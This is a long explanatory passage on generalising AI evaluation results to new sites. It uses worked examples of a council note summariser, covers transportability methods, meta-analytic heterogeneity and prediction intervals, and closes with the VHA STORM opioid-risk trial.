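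The other route is to model how the result depends on a case's characteristics and average the model's predictions over the new population. Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, compared this with weighting in a simulation of programmers who review code with or without generative AI. In the simulation, AI helps inexperienced reviewers most, and they are also the easiest to recruit. Simply comparing participants who had AI with those who didn't greatly overstated the benefit for the whole population of 1,000. Both methods corrected for this, but the weighted estimates varied much more over 50 runs. The modelled estimates were steadier because they used a fitted line to predict results for experienced reviewers, who rarely took part, but with real data nobody would know whether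 that line was right.

### When the same kind of case fails more often elsewhere

The prediction of 4.0% is correct only if each kind of case fails as often at the new council as at the studied ones. Suppose the new council's complex cases actually fail 15% of the time. Its true failure rate is then 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 1% = 9.4%, but the formula still gives 4.0%, with the same margin of error. Nobody has marked a draft from the new council, so the calculation includes no data that could show the difference.

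Complex cases may fail more often at the new council because of a characteristic that nobody recorded. Suppose they fail 33% of the time when the interview goes through an interpreter and 3% of the time when it doesn't. If interpreters take part in 10% of complex interviews at the studied councils, complex cases there fail 6% of the time. If interpreters take part in 40% at the new council, complex cases there fail 15% of the time. An analyst who had recorded the use of interpreters could have split complex cases by it and correctly predicted the new council's overall failure rate of 9.4%. But if the cause is a poor microphone or a different prompt at the new council, sorting the cases more finely won't help.

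Steingrimsson and colleagues call characteristics like the use of an interpreter "prediction error modifiers", because the size of the error varies with them. Analysts can look for these in the marked drafts from the studied councils. A characteristic can make the prediction inaccurate only if it affects errors and is more common in some councils than in others.

Comparing average outcomes at the studied councils and a new council is not enough to show that an AI system will be as accurate at the new one. Suppose complex cases take ten weeks on average in both places, and the system predicts ten weeks for every case. At the studied councils, half the cases take nine weeks and half take eleven, so each prediction is off by one week. At the new council, half take five weeks and half take fifteen, so each prediction is off by five.

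A small sample of marked drafts from the new council is much more informative, and silent running can supply it. If assessors mark 100 complex drafts there, they will find about 15 failures where the formula predicted 6, a gap that chance would rarely produce. They can also weight the new results to match the original population, as *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) recommends for clinical prediction models. With the original 20% of complex cases, the new council's failure rate would be 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 1% = 3.8%, compared with 2.0% in the studied councils, so case mix can't explain the whole difference.

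Without such a sample, the assumption has to be justified by knowledge of the work. Experience elsewhere is discouraging. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) cites an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

### Kinds of case that no studied site had

The formula also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the new population also occurs in the studied sites. Suppose the new council holds 5% of its interviews by telephone and the studied councils hold none. The failure rate for telephone interviews is then unknown, so the formula cannot give a single overall rate. If the other 95% of cases fail at 4.0%, the overall rate must lie between 3.8%, if no telephone interview fails, and 8.8%, if they all do. That range might still be narrow enough for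 a decision.

A study provides much less evidence about a population that differs more from the one studied. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) used data from a real trial of text messages that offered people either home kits or walk-in appointments for sexually transmitted infection tests. They removed the women's data and asked what the remaining results implied for a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. Among the men, 53% of those offered home kits took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered appointments.

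The clinic could limit the question to men, but it would still have to decide what to offer women. It could ignore gender, which assumes that the difference between home kits and appointments is the same for women as for men. Or it could add outside knowledge about women, from other studies or experts, with a range for how uncertain that knowledge is. Zivich and colleagues prefer the last option, and they argue that the simpler ones also assume something about women, which is that no adjustment is needed. Their method recovered the right answer when they supplied accurate outside information. They had taken that information from the full trial, including the women they had removed, so the test shows that good knowledge can make up for the missing data, but it doesn't show that a clinic would have such knowledge.

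Recording more characteristics makes it more plausible that cases of the same kind fail equally often everywhere, but it also makes overlap less likely, because it divides the cases into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 kinds of case, more than the 1,000 marked drafts. Some kinds will be missing from the sample by chance and others because the studied councils never handle them, and the data may not show which is which. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) therefore recommends using knowledge of the subject to judge both conditions.

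### Diagrams that mark where populations differ

The formula can be wrong even when the recorded case mix clearly differs. Suppose the new council labels 60% of its cases complex only because it defines the word more broadly, and its cases are otherwise like those elsewhere. The right prediction is then 2.0%, without reweighting. Pearl and Bareinboim make this point with language skills. If New Yorkers score differently from people in Los Angeles because they are older, their age may change how they respond to a treatment. If they are the same age but learned the language earlier, the difference in scores is irrelevant. The data can look identical in both situations if nobody recorded age.

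An analyst can use Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams to record which explanation they believe. Variables are drawn as points, with arrows from causes to effects. A square with an arrow to a variable marks a possible difference between the two populations. In a diagram for the councils, arrows would run from case complexity and summariser use to errors in the filed notes. A square pointing at complexity means that councils may have different case mixes, which the formula can handle. A square pointing at errors means that the same kind of case, handled with the same tool, may turn out differently at the new council.

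Leaving a square out of the diagram assumes that this part of the process works the same way in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", but anyone who reads a diagram can challenge a missing square.

The diagrams also help analysts avoid sorting cases by something the system changes. If officers hold shorter interviews once they have the summariser, interview length is partly a result of the tool. Analysts would then need to use the mix of long and short interviews that the new council would have with the tool, because the council's current mix could mislead them.

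For some diagrams, no formula is valid. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) explain how to prove this in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*. The proof needs two accounts of how the world works that fit the diagram and agree on all the available data, including experimental results from the studied sites, but give different answers for the new population.

An invented council can illustrate their simplest example. Half its cases are urgent, but nobody records which. Officers already use an AI tool for every urgent case and for no others, and every case note so far has been good. On one account, notes at this council are good whatever the officers do, so using the tool for every case would be fine. On another, urgent cases need the tool but it spoils the others, so using it for every case would ruin half the notes. Both accounts fit the council's records perfectly.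 They differ only in what happens at this council, so no trial at the studied sites, however large, can decide between them.

The algorithm in the 2013 paper takes any diagram of this type and either produces a valid formula or finds the pattern that rules one out. Its answer is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. If a council has no AI users, a square pointing at errors is enough to prevent an exact prediction, because the council has no records of what happens with the tool. An analyst would need good reasons to leave that square out for a housing office with different staff, training and software.

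### Why effects are harder to transport than failure rates

A system's effect depends on the software, how good the service was beforehand, and how carefully staff check the output. In the earlier example, the summariser had the same failure rate at two councils but improved the filed notes at one and made them worse at the other. Anyone who used one council's results to predict the other's would have predicted the failure rate correctly but got the direction of the effect wrong.

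Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make much the same point about diagnosis. A trial in which doctors do better with an AI system is evidence for the combination of model, doctors and workflow it tested. The doctors may have corrected the system's mistakes, so the trial doesn't show that the system would be safe without them.

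An effect can sometimes carry over even when the outcomes don't. Suppose that, for complex cases, the studied councils filed 10 bad notes per 100 without the summariser and 8 with it, and that the new council files 20 without it. The summariser might bring a similar improvement at the new council, although the rate there would be unlikely to fall to 8. Cao and Yang (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability*, compare the assumption that effects are the same for each kind of case with the stricter assumption that outcomes are the same. They prove that the less strict assumption gives less precise estimates.

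Assuming equal effects also means choosing whether the effect is absolute or proportional. A new council that files 20 bad notes per 100 without the summariser would file 18 with it if the summariser prevents 2 per 100 everywhere, but 16 if it prevents a fifth of bad notes everywhere. If the studied councils all started at about 10 per 100, their results fit both assumptions equally well, because a fifth of 10 is 2.

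Taking part in a study can also change the outcome. Officers who know that assessors will mark their notes may take more care. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh, 2024) shows that the effect measured in a trial can still hold in ordinary service if the extra care helps equally with and without the treatment. But if being assessed mainly makes officers check AI drafts more closely, the trial will overstate the benefit.

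Chiu and Dahabreh (2026), in *Comparing randomized trials*, apply similar reasoning to pairs of trials. They show that the usual transport conditions don't guarantee that two trials will agree, even after adjustment for who took part, because the same treatment may come with different monitoring and support in each trial. These differences don't affect the comparison if the practices have no effect on outcomes, have the same effect in both trials, or change outcomes equally with and without the treatment. Both papers are about medicine, but councils could face the same problem if a supplier sent trainers to the first 20 and a video to the next hundred.

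### Twenty councils are only twenty observations

Training and software integration vary by council, while complexity and the use of an interpreter vary by case. The studied councils may supply thousands of marked drafts, but only 20 observations of how a council's own characteristics change the result. If analysts sort the councils by whether they are large, whether they connect the summariser to their case-management software and whether supervisors check a sample of notes, there are eight kinds of council, with an average of two and a half studied councils in each. Some kinds will probably have none, so overlap fails for councils long before it fails for cases.

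Weighting by case can hide this problem. If 180 of the 200 complex drafts came from two councils, the prediction of 4.0% would depend mostly on how the system performed at those two. The margin of error calculated earlier would then be too narrow, because it treated every draft as independent evidence. Analysts can get a more realistic margin by resampling whole councils instead of single drafts, although the result is still rough with so few councils. Councils also differ in ways that case mix doesn't explain, and the between-site spread measures the uncertainty this adds.

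A department planning a national rollout can reduce the problem by choosing first sites that resemble the later ones. If most later councils will paste text across by hand, several of the first 20 should do so too. The department would learn nothing about those councils by marking an extra thousand drafts at a council with well-connected systems.

### When nobody knows what the system will be asked

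To use the formula, an analyst must know what share of cases in the new population is of each kind. Mukundan and colleagues object that these shares may be unknown for open-ended use of a large language model. An analyst can assume a probability distribution over all possible conversations, but this gives no reason to think that real conversations will follow it. What people type depends on their choices, the design of the screen and the model's previous answers. If the shares are unknown, a model's average benchmark score doesn't guarantee how well it will perform in a particular use.

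This objection is serious for predicting the failure rate of a chatbot that residents can ask about anything. It is weaker for the summariser, because housing interviews cover much the same questions everywhere and the resident never talks to the model. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow like this may allow a defensible estimate. The new council can record a sample of its own interviews and use them to estimate the shares without marking any drafts. The estimate will go out of date if officers change how they interview once they have the tool.

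Where no such boundary exists, Mukundan and colleagues suggest testing particular scenarios and making narrower claims. For example, a council could report that a chatbot gave correct advice in 97 of 100 test conversations about rent arrears, without inferring a failure rate for all conversations. They also want regulators to require a statement of the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions that the evidence covers. A council would then at least know when it went outside those limits.

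Analysts can reweight free text if they have a sample of it. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, convert each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They use the embeddings to give more weight to the human-rated examples that resemble the new setting. They also train a model to predict the human ratings, partly from the ratings of a language model told to answer as a person of a certain age or background would.

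The estimate is the average predicted rating in the new setting, plus a correction for the predictor's average error on the reweighted examples. If the predictor gives a failure rate of 3% and is one percentage point too low on those examples, the estimate is 4%. The method is "doubly robust", which means it works if either the predictor or the weights are good enough. In tests on fully and partly synthetic data, its confidence intervals stayed reliable under more sampling bias than those of rival methods.

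This partly answers the objection, but only where someone can collect a representative sample of texts from the new setting. Guerdan and colleagues still assume that the same kind of rater would give the same content the same rating in both places. The weights can become very unstable with text, because documents can differ in so many ways that few rated examples closely resemble the new ones.

If a language model also marks the drafts, its marking accuracy has to carry over to the new population too. Suppose an automated judge flags 90% of bad drafts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In a test set where half the drafts are bad, about 95% of its flags are correct. At a council where 2% of drafts are bad, only about 27% of its flags are correct, even with the same error rates. The judge may also do worse on unfamiliar material. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a test for whether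 the link between a judge's scores and the true outcomes still holds in a new environment.

### Methods that replace the sameness assumption

Several recent methods allow the same kind of case to give different results in different places, and each needs some other assumption instead.

Jin and colleagues assume that the differences analysts can measure between populations indicate how large the unmeasured ones might be. They used 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments. Adjusting for participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political views, did not reliably predict results at other sites. However, the differences in results that remained after adjustment were often smaller than the differences in those characteristics, when both were measured on a suitable common scale. They therefore use the difference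 in characteristics as a limit on the remaining difference and widen the prediction interval to match. These intervals were reliable and much shorter than intervals that allow for the worst case.

The laboratories were all trying to follow the same instructions, so their differences were mostly small and accidental. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold when the differences are deliberate, for instance if one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. A council with an ordinary case mix and an unusual software set-up would look similar to the others on paper but could get very different results.

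Bateni, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Treatment Effect Transportability across Heterogeneous Sites*, predict a treatment's results in a new place by comparing outcomes without the treatment there and in a studied place. Suppose notes at a studied council take 60 minutes without the summariser and 40 with it, while notes at the new council take 90 minutes without it. If everything at the new council takes one and a half times as long, notes there should take 60 minutes with the summariser. If every note takes 30 minutes more, perhaps because of an extra form, they should take 70. The method compares the whole range of outcomes, along with characteristics that mean the same in both places, to work out how to convert results from one place to the other.

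The method then assumes that the same conversion applies to cases with the treatment, which nobody can test until the new site has treated cases. Bateni and colleagues consider this plausible when a site differs in ways that affect all its cases alike, and doubtful when it uses the treatment differently. The assumption would be doubtful for a council where officers paste text across by hand. The method also cannot estimate the summariser's failure rate, because a council without the system has no AI drafts to compare.

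Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, give a range of answers where Bareinboim and Pearl's theory can only show that no exact formula exists. They can do this even without data from the new population, but the analyst has to set a limit on how far the process there could differ. A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how much depends on that limit. If the failure rate at the new council could differ by up to 4 percentage points for complex cases and half a point for simple ones, the overall rate lies between 1.4% and 6.6%. The true rate of 9.4% in the earlier example is outside that range. Raising the limit for complex cases to 9 points would include it, but the range would then run from 0.2% to 9.6%, too wide to be much use to the council.

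Cao and Yang's method applies once the new site has some results, both with and without the treatment. It selects studied sites whose effects agree with those results and borrows data only from them. In their simulations and an analysis of real data, this gave more precise estimates than using the new site's data alone. A small council's own results will be noisy at first, however, so sites that differ substantially from it may still appear to agree.

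## Measuring how much the sites differ

Councils with the same true failure rate will still get different results, because assessors mark only a sample of drafts at each. Suppose the summariser fails in 2% of drafts at all 20 councils and assessors mark 200 drafts from each one. They would find an average of four failures per council, but by chance alone the best council would typically have one and the worst eight. A league table would then show failure rates from 0.5% to 4%.

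Predicting the result at a 21st council requires knowing how much the true rates differ, apart from this chance variation. The standard methods come from meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of separate studies. Medical researchers use it to compare trials, and here each council takes the place of a study.

### Separating chance from real differences

A random-effects model assumes two layers of variation:

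$$y_i \sim N(\theta_i,\ \sigma_i^2), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu,\ \tau^2)$$

The raw result at council *i* ($y_i$) varies by chance around that council's true result ($\theta_i$), with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The true results vary around an average ($\mu$) with standard deviation tau ($\tau$), the between-site spread. The two variances add up, so each raw result has a variance of $\sigma_i^2+\tau^2$. Analysts can work out the variance due to chance from the number of drafts marked, and the remaining variance reflects real differences between councils.

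For example, suppose the raw failure rates at the 20 councils average 2% and have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. With 200 drafts per council, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 0.99 points. Subtracting the chance variance (0.98) from the raw variance (1.96) leaves 0.98 for real differences, so tau is about one percentage point, and the raw standard deviation is about 40% too large. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, warn against predicting future results from the spread of raw ones, because that spread includes chance variation.

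The model also improves the estimate for each studied council. When chance and real differences contribute equally to the variation in raw rates, as in this example, the best estimate lies about halfway between the council's raw rate and the average. A council with a raw rate of 4% probably has a true rate closer to 3%.

Tau includes differences in marking as well as performance. If a strict assessor marks one council's drafts and a lenient one marks another's, the model treats the resulting gap in scores as a difference in performance. Giving every assessor a mixture of drafts from all the councils avoids this. Analysts can also reweight each council's drafts to a common case mix before estimating tau, so that it measures only the differences that case mix doesn't explain.

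Percentage points are awkward for rare failures. If the average failure rate is 2% and the standard deviation across sites is one percentage point, a site more than two standard deviations below the average would have a negative rate. Analysts therefore usually work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of failures divided by the number of successes. A 2% failure rate has odds of 2/98 and log-odds of −3.89. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the predicted rate can never fall below zero. Around an average of 2%, a standard deviation of one percentage point is roughly 0.5 in log-odds.

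### What a new council can expect

If the true log-odds follow a normal distribution, 95% of councils lie within 1.96 tau of the average. With a typical rate of 2% and a tau of 0.5, the range is −3.89 ± 0.98 in log-odds, or failure rates of roughly 0.8% to 5.2%. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of research on breathlessness, uses almost the same calculation for proportions and does not combine results where the range is wider than ten percentage points.

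This range treats the average and tau as if analysts knew them exactly. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, gives a formula for a prediction interval that allows for some of the uncertainty:

$$M \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\tau^2+SE(M)^2}$$

Here *M* is the estimated average, *SE(M)* is its standard error, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the number of sites, *k*, shrinks. For 20 councils with 200 marked drafts each, the standard error is about 0.16 and the multiplier is 2.09, so the interval widens to between 0.7% and 5.8%. If only five councils produced the same average and tau, the interval would run from 0.4% to 9.6%.

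Reports of a rollout are more likely to quote the confidence interval for the average, which for the 20 councils is about 1.4% to 2.8%. A new council could easily misread this as the range of rates it should expect. With 200 councils, the confidence interval would shrink to between 1.8% and 2.2%, because the average would be estimated more precisely. The prediction interval would still run from about 0.8% to 5.2%, because the councils would still differ from one another as much as before.

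Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, illustrate the difference with two invented sets of ten trials of a blood pressure drug. Both sets have the same average benefit, 0.33 standard deviations, and the same confidence interval, 0.18 to 0.48. The results in one set differ only by chance, but in the other the drug's true effect varies between trials, and the prediction interval runs from a benefit of 0.76 to a harm of 0.09. When Riley and colleagues checked 44 Cochrane reviews that used random-effects models, none correctly described the summary result as an average of differing effects.

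The usual statistics therefore address different questions:

| Statistic | Question | Value for the 20 councils |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | How precisely do we know the average? | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| Tau | How far from the average are true site results, typically? | 0.5 in log-odds, or about one percentage point |
| I-squared | What share of the variation in raw results is real? | About 50% |
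| Prediction interval | Where will the true result at a new, comparable site probably fall? | 0.7% to 5.8% |

I-squared, $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, depends on how many cases each site contributes as well as on how much the sites differ, as *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* points out. People often take it for a measure of the differences alone. If assessors marked 2,000 drafts per council instead of 200, I-squared would rise from 50% to 91%, and the label for the councils' differences under Cochrane's rough guide would change from perhaps moderate to considerable. The differences themselves, which tau measures, would stay the same. However, *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only about a quarter of the meta-analyses it surveyed reported tau or its square.

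A council deciding whether to join may care most about the chance of an unacceptable result. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose reporting the share of comparable settings where the result is expected to pass a given threshold. They reanalysed 22 studies of exercise programmes for people with heart failure, counting an improvement of at least 5 points in quality of life as worthwhile. The average improvement was 7.4 points, but they expected a worthwhile benefit in 65% of comparable settings and a worsening of at least 5 points in 2.6%. The same calculation for the summariser puts the true failure rate above 4% in about one in ten comparable councils.

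All of these predictions assume that the new council is comparable to the earlier ones. Higgins and colleagues call this exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results, analysts have no reason to expect a higher or lower rate at one site than at another. The condition fails if they know that the 21st council will paste text across by hand while most of the first 20 had connected systems. The first 20 also volunteered, so the interval applies to the new council only if it is a similar kind of volunteer.

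### The spread of effects

Effects vary between sites too, and the same formulas apply, but the trial design matters more here. *Extending the I-squared statistic to describe treatment effect heterogeneity* (Hemming, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) explains that an ordinary parallel trial can't measure this spread. Each site either has the system or doesn't, so a council where the system works badly looks the same as one whose notes were always poor. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site spends time in both conditions, so analysts can add a separate effect for each site to the standard model. Adding a baseline period to a parallel trial would also allow this, but only the half of the sites that received the system would contribute.

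In the wedge, the first councils use the summariser for much longer than the last. If its benefit fades with use and the model ignores this, the first councils will seem to gain less than the last, and the estimate of tau will include some of this change over time.

### Why a few sites say little about the spread

With five councils, analysts have only five results from which to estimate both an average and a spread. Suppose the true tau is 0.5 and assessors mark 200 drafts at each council. By an approximate calculation, the estimated tau will be zero in about 27% of such studies, because five councils can easily get similar results by chance. In others it will be as high as 1.1. An estimate of zero suggests that every council has a 2% failure rate, while an estimate of 1.1 suggests that rates range from 0.2% to 15%. With twenty councils, the chance of a zero estimate falls to about 4%, but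 estimates as high as 0.8 remain possible.

Real data sets have the same problem. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed 14 comparisons of how well people with and without eating disorders switch between tasks. The average difference was 0.36 standard deviations, and the plausible values of tau ran from almost zero to 0.44. The groups might have differed by nearly the same amount in every comparison, or the difference might have been absent in some and very large in others.

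The prediction interval allows for this uncertainty only roughly. *Random effects meta‐analysis* (Partlett and Riley, 2016) reports simulations in which chance and real differences contributed equally to the variation in results, as in the example of the 20 councils. The standard 95% interval contained the true result of a new study only 88% of the time with ten studies of equal size, and 95% of the time with 100.

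A method whose prediction intervals cover 95% of true effects on average can still be far off in a particular meta-analysis. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the true distribution each simulated interval covered. One method averaged close to 95% with only five studies, but about 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. When the true spread was small, a standard method often produced intervals that covered only about 40%, even with 30 studies, because it had estimated tau as zero.

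The number of sites needed depends on how large the real differences between sites are compared with chance variation. Cochrane encourages prediction intervals once there are about five studies, which looks like too few when real differences and chance variation are similar in size. In simulations by Mátrai and colleagues, 15 studies were enough for the intervals to have roughly correct average coverage when real differences were clearly larger than chance variation, but not when real differences were small.

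Evaluators who can't recruit more councils can reduce the chance variation at each one by marking more drafts. When real variance was ten times the chance variance, Partlett and Riley's intervals had close to 95% coverage with five equal-sized studies. Reaching that ratio for the summariser would take about 2,000 marked drafts per council. The interval from five councils would still be wide, but it would be less likely to be misleadingly narrow.

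### Failing to find a difference

Analysts often begin with a significance test of whether the sites differ at all. The usual test, Cochran's Q, divides each site's squared distance from the average by its chance variance, adds up the results, and checks whether the total is larger than chance would produce. In the running example, where true rates range from about 0.8% to 5.2%, the test would detect the differences only about 31% of the time with five councils and 71% with 20.

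When a heterogeneity test covers only a few sites, a non-significant result is very weak evidence that the sites are alike, and Cochrane tells reviewers not to treat it as evidence of that. With many large sites, the test detects differences too small to matter. Cochrane also advises against using the test to choose between a random-effects model and one that assumes a single common result.

Replacing the test with I-squared does not solve the problem. Von Hippel (2015) calculated in *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* that, with seven studies, I-squared averages 12% when there are no real differences and only 52% when real differences account for 80% of the variation. A department that saw an I-squared of 30% in a seven-council pilot would have learned very little about whether the councils differed.

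### Explaining the differences

If councils differ, the department can look for reasons with meta-regression, which relates each site's result to characteristics such as its size or how it connects the software. Cochrane repeats the usual advice to have at least ten sites for each characteristic, and more if few sites have it.

The last column of the table gives the smallest difference in the odds of failure that the analysis would detect 80% of the time, assuming that half the councils have a given characteristic, assessors mark 200 drafts at each council, and other differences leave a tau of 0.5.

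| Councils | Characteristics the analysis can include | Smallest difference it will usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.2 times the odds |
| 20 | 2 | 2.6 times the odds |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5 times the odds |

With 20 councils, the analysis could usually tell a failure rate of 2% from one of 5%, but would often miss a difference between 2% and 3%. If only two of the 20 paste text by hand, pasting would have to multiply the odds of failure by almost five to be detectable with the same reliability. Testing ten characteristics that are irrelevant to failure and unrelated to each other, each at the usual 5% level, gives a 40% chance that at least one falsely seems to matter, which is why Cochrane advises analysts to choose a few in advance.

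Adding more councils won't separate the effects of characteristics that always occur together. If every council with connected software also received in-person training, regression can't show which of the two reduced failures. Drawing lots for start dates doesn't help, because the lottery sets only when a council starts, not its characteristics. The department could also randomise which kind of training each council receives and compare the two kinds directly.

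Averages for whole councils can also hide differences within them. In the earlier example, complex interviews failed far more often with an interpreter than without one. If interpreters take part in 10% of complex interviews at every council, a regression on that percentage will not detect this difference, however many councils it includes. Comparing interviews within a council would clearly show it. Cochrane considers comparisons within studies more reliable than comparisons between studies.

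Evaluators may also ask whether the summariser helps most where notes used to be worst. If a council's notes happen to contain unusually many mistakes in the weeks before the start date, its baseline will look bad and its later improvement will look large, even if the system did nothing. Plotting improvement against baseline will therefore show a relationship that is partly due to chance. Cochrane recommends using statistical corrections for this.

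### Holding out whole sites

A regression or transport formula may fit the studied councils well and still predict poorly elsewhere. Leave-one-site-out testing checks for this. Analysts set aside one council, predict its result from the other 19, compare the prediction with the actual result, and repeat this for each council.

Setting aside a random tenth of the drafts would be a much easier test to pass, because drafts from the same council would be on both sides of the split. Fuentes and Patterson (2026) make this point in *A Hybrid Spatial Statistical Learning Framework for Individualized Probability Estimation*, which uses brain scans of 860 people from 20 research sites to estimate the probability that a person has autism. A random split would have let their model learn the quirks of each site's scanner, so they held out whole sites. Their model gave more accurate probabilities than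 a simpler one at 18 of the 20 sites, though it was hardly better at ranking people with autism above those without. This was a research model, not a system in use, but the same test would work for a council's software.

A fair test must also allow for chance variation in the left-out council's results. In the running example, the prediction interval for a council's true rate runs from 0.7% to 5.8%, but its raw rate in 200 drafts could reasonably fall between about 0.4% and 8.6%. Analysts who compared raw results with the narrower range would reject a sound prediction too often. With the wider range, they should expect about one result in 20 to fall outside it. The 20 tests also overlap heavily, since any two use predictions built from 18 of the same councils.

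### When no failures appear

Some failures are too rare for a sample to contain any. Suppose assessors check 4,000 drafts and find none that attribute a threat of violence to the wrong person. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials with more than 30 patients. In this example, the upper 95% bound is 3/4,000, or 0.075%.

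The bound is much higher for subgroups. The same rule applies to them, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug trials. If one interview in 20 goes through an interpreter, the sample includes 200 such interviews, and their bound is 1.5%. The bound also assumes that assessors recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles.

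The rule treats the 4,000 cases as independent, but cases from the same council share software, staff and microphones. Statisticians measure this with the intra-site correlation (ρ), the share of the total variation between cases that comes from differences between sites. The design effect shows how much it inflates the variance of an average, given *m* cases per site:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

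With 200 cases at each of 20 councils and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99. The 4,000 cases then give about as much information as 1,340 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.075% to about 0.22%. In a service with 100,000 interviews a year, this raises the bound from 75 such failures a year to about 220.

The 0.22% figure is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, which isn't quite the same as the chance of seeing no failures. A fuller calculation gives about 0.14% with the same correlation, assuming true site rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions. Evaluators can't estimate the correlation from twenty councils with no failures, so they have to take it from other data or try several values.

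Adding cases at the same councils soon stops helping. By the same approximation:

| Sample | Marked drafts | Equivalent independent drafts | Upper bound if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 councils, 200 drafts each | 4,000 | 1,340 | 0.22% |
| 20 councils, 2,000 drafts each | 40,000 | 1,910 | 0.16% |
| 200 councils, 20 drafts each | 4,000 | 3,360 | 0.09% |

Doing ten times as much marking at the original councils lowers the bound by less than a third, while spreading the original 4,000 drafts over ten times as many councils lowers it by more than half.

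Some failures affect a whole site at once, such as a faulty integration that files notes under the wrong resident's name. For these, each council counts as one observation, and the number of cases hardly matters. If none of the 20 councils has such a failure, the rate among comparable councils could still be up to 14%, using the exact version of the rule.

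## Randomised trials of AI across many sites

The US Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which treats former members of the armed forces, has run a trial much like the one imagined for the 20 councils, but in all 140 of its medical centres. Its software, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), predicts which patients on opioid painkillers are likely to have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. A dashboard shows staff the prediction, the patient's risk factors and advice from clinical guidelines.

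### A whole health system in two waves

In 2018 the VHA ordered its centres to set up teams from several disciplines to review the care of every patient whom the dashboard labelled "very high" risk. At first the label covered the top 1% of predicted risks nationally. A lottery then decided whether each centre would extend it to the top 5% in February or August 2019. The trial followed the 44,042 patients between those two thresholds, of whom 11,845 entered after their centre had extended the label.

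All the centres already had the dashboard, so the trial measured the effect of requiring them to review more of the flagged patients. It doesn't show what a hospital would gain by installing such a tool for the first time. It also doesn't show that the model flagged the right patients, because the trial had no comparison group in which staff chose patients another way, such as by opioid dose.

The share of patients who had a review rose from 4.2% without the label to 29.8% with it. In each group, 12.2% of patients had at least one serious adverse event in their medical record, such as an overdose, a fall or a suicide-related event, during about four months of follow-up. But after adjustment for the month, the centre and patients' characteristics, the odds of dying were 22% lower with the label (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94).

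STORM's evaluators suggest that better detection could explain why deaths fell while recorded events did not. VHA records include an adverse event only if VHA staff document it, and a patient who has had a review may see those staff more often. Suppose that without the programme, 15 in 100 patients have an event and staff record 80% of these, or 12. If the programme prevents two of the events but staff record 92% of the other 13, the records still show about 12. Death records don't have this problem, because they are complete whether or not a patient returns to the VHA.

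However, the evaluators added death as an outcome only after the trial had begun, and called that analysis exploratory. They also tested nine kinds of adverse event and a combined measure. The confidence interval for deaths implies a p-value of about 0.008, but a simple correction for testing eleven outcomes would require one below 0.0045.

The effect is also surprisingly large. An odds ratio of 0.78 means about 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The wider label led to reviews for about 256 more patients per 1,000, of whom about 17 would have died during follow-up at the control group's death rate. If the reviews accounted for the whole reduction, they would have had to prevent about four in five of these deaths. Staff may have reviewed the sickest patients first, and the label may have helped in other ways, since patients who had it also received more drug screens, overdose-reversal kits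 and similar measures. The true effect may also be near the weaker end of the interval, about four fewer deaths per 1,000.

The benefit appears only after adjustment. In the raw figures, 6.9% of patients with the label died, compared with 6.7% of those without it. The raw comparison isn't fair, because patients with the label entered the trial later. The evaluators also stopped following control patients when their centre switched, which left less time to observe deaths among them. The adjusted figure is therefore better, but its accuracy depends on the model used for the adjustment.

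That model has a single effect for all exposure times. The evaluators had planned a survival analysis that assumes a constant relative effect throughout follow-up, but dropped it because the effect changed over time. STORM has the same two-wave layout as the earlier example in which a harmful system looked helpful, but STORM's long first period makes such a reversal less likely.

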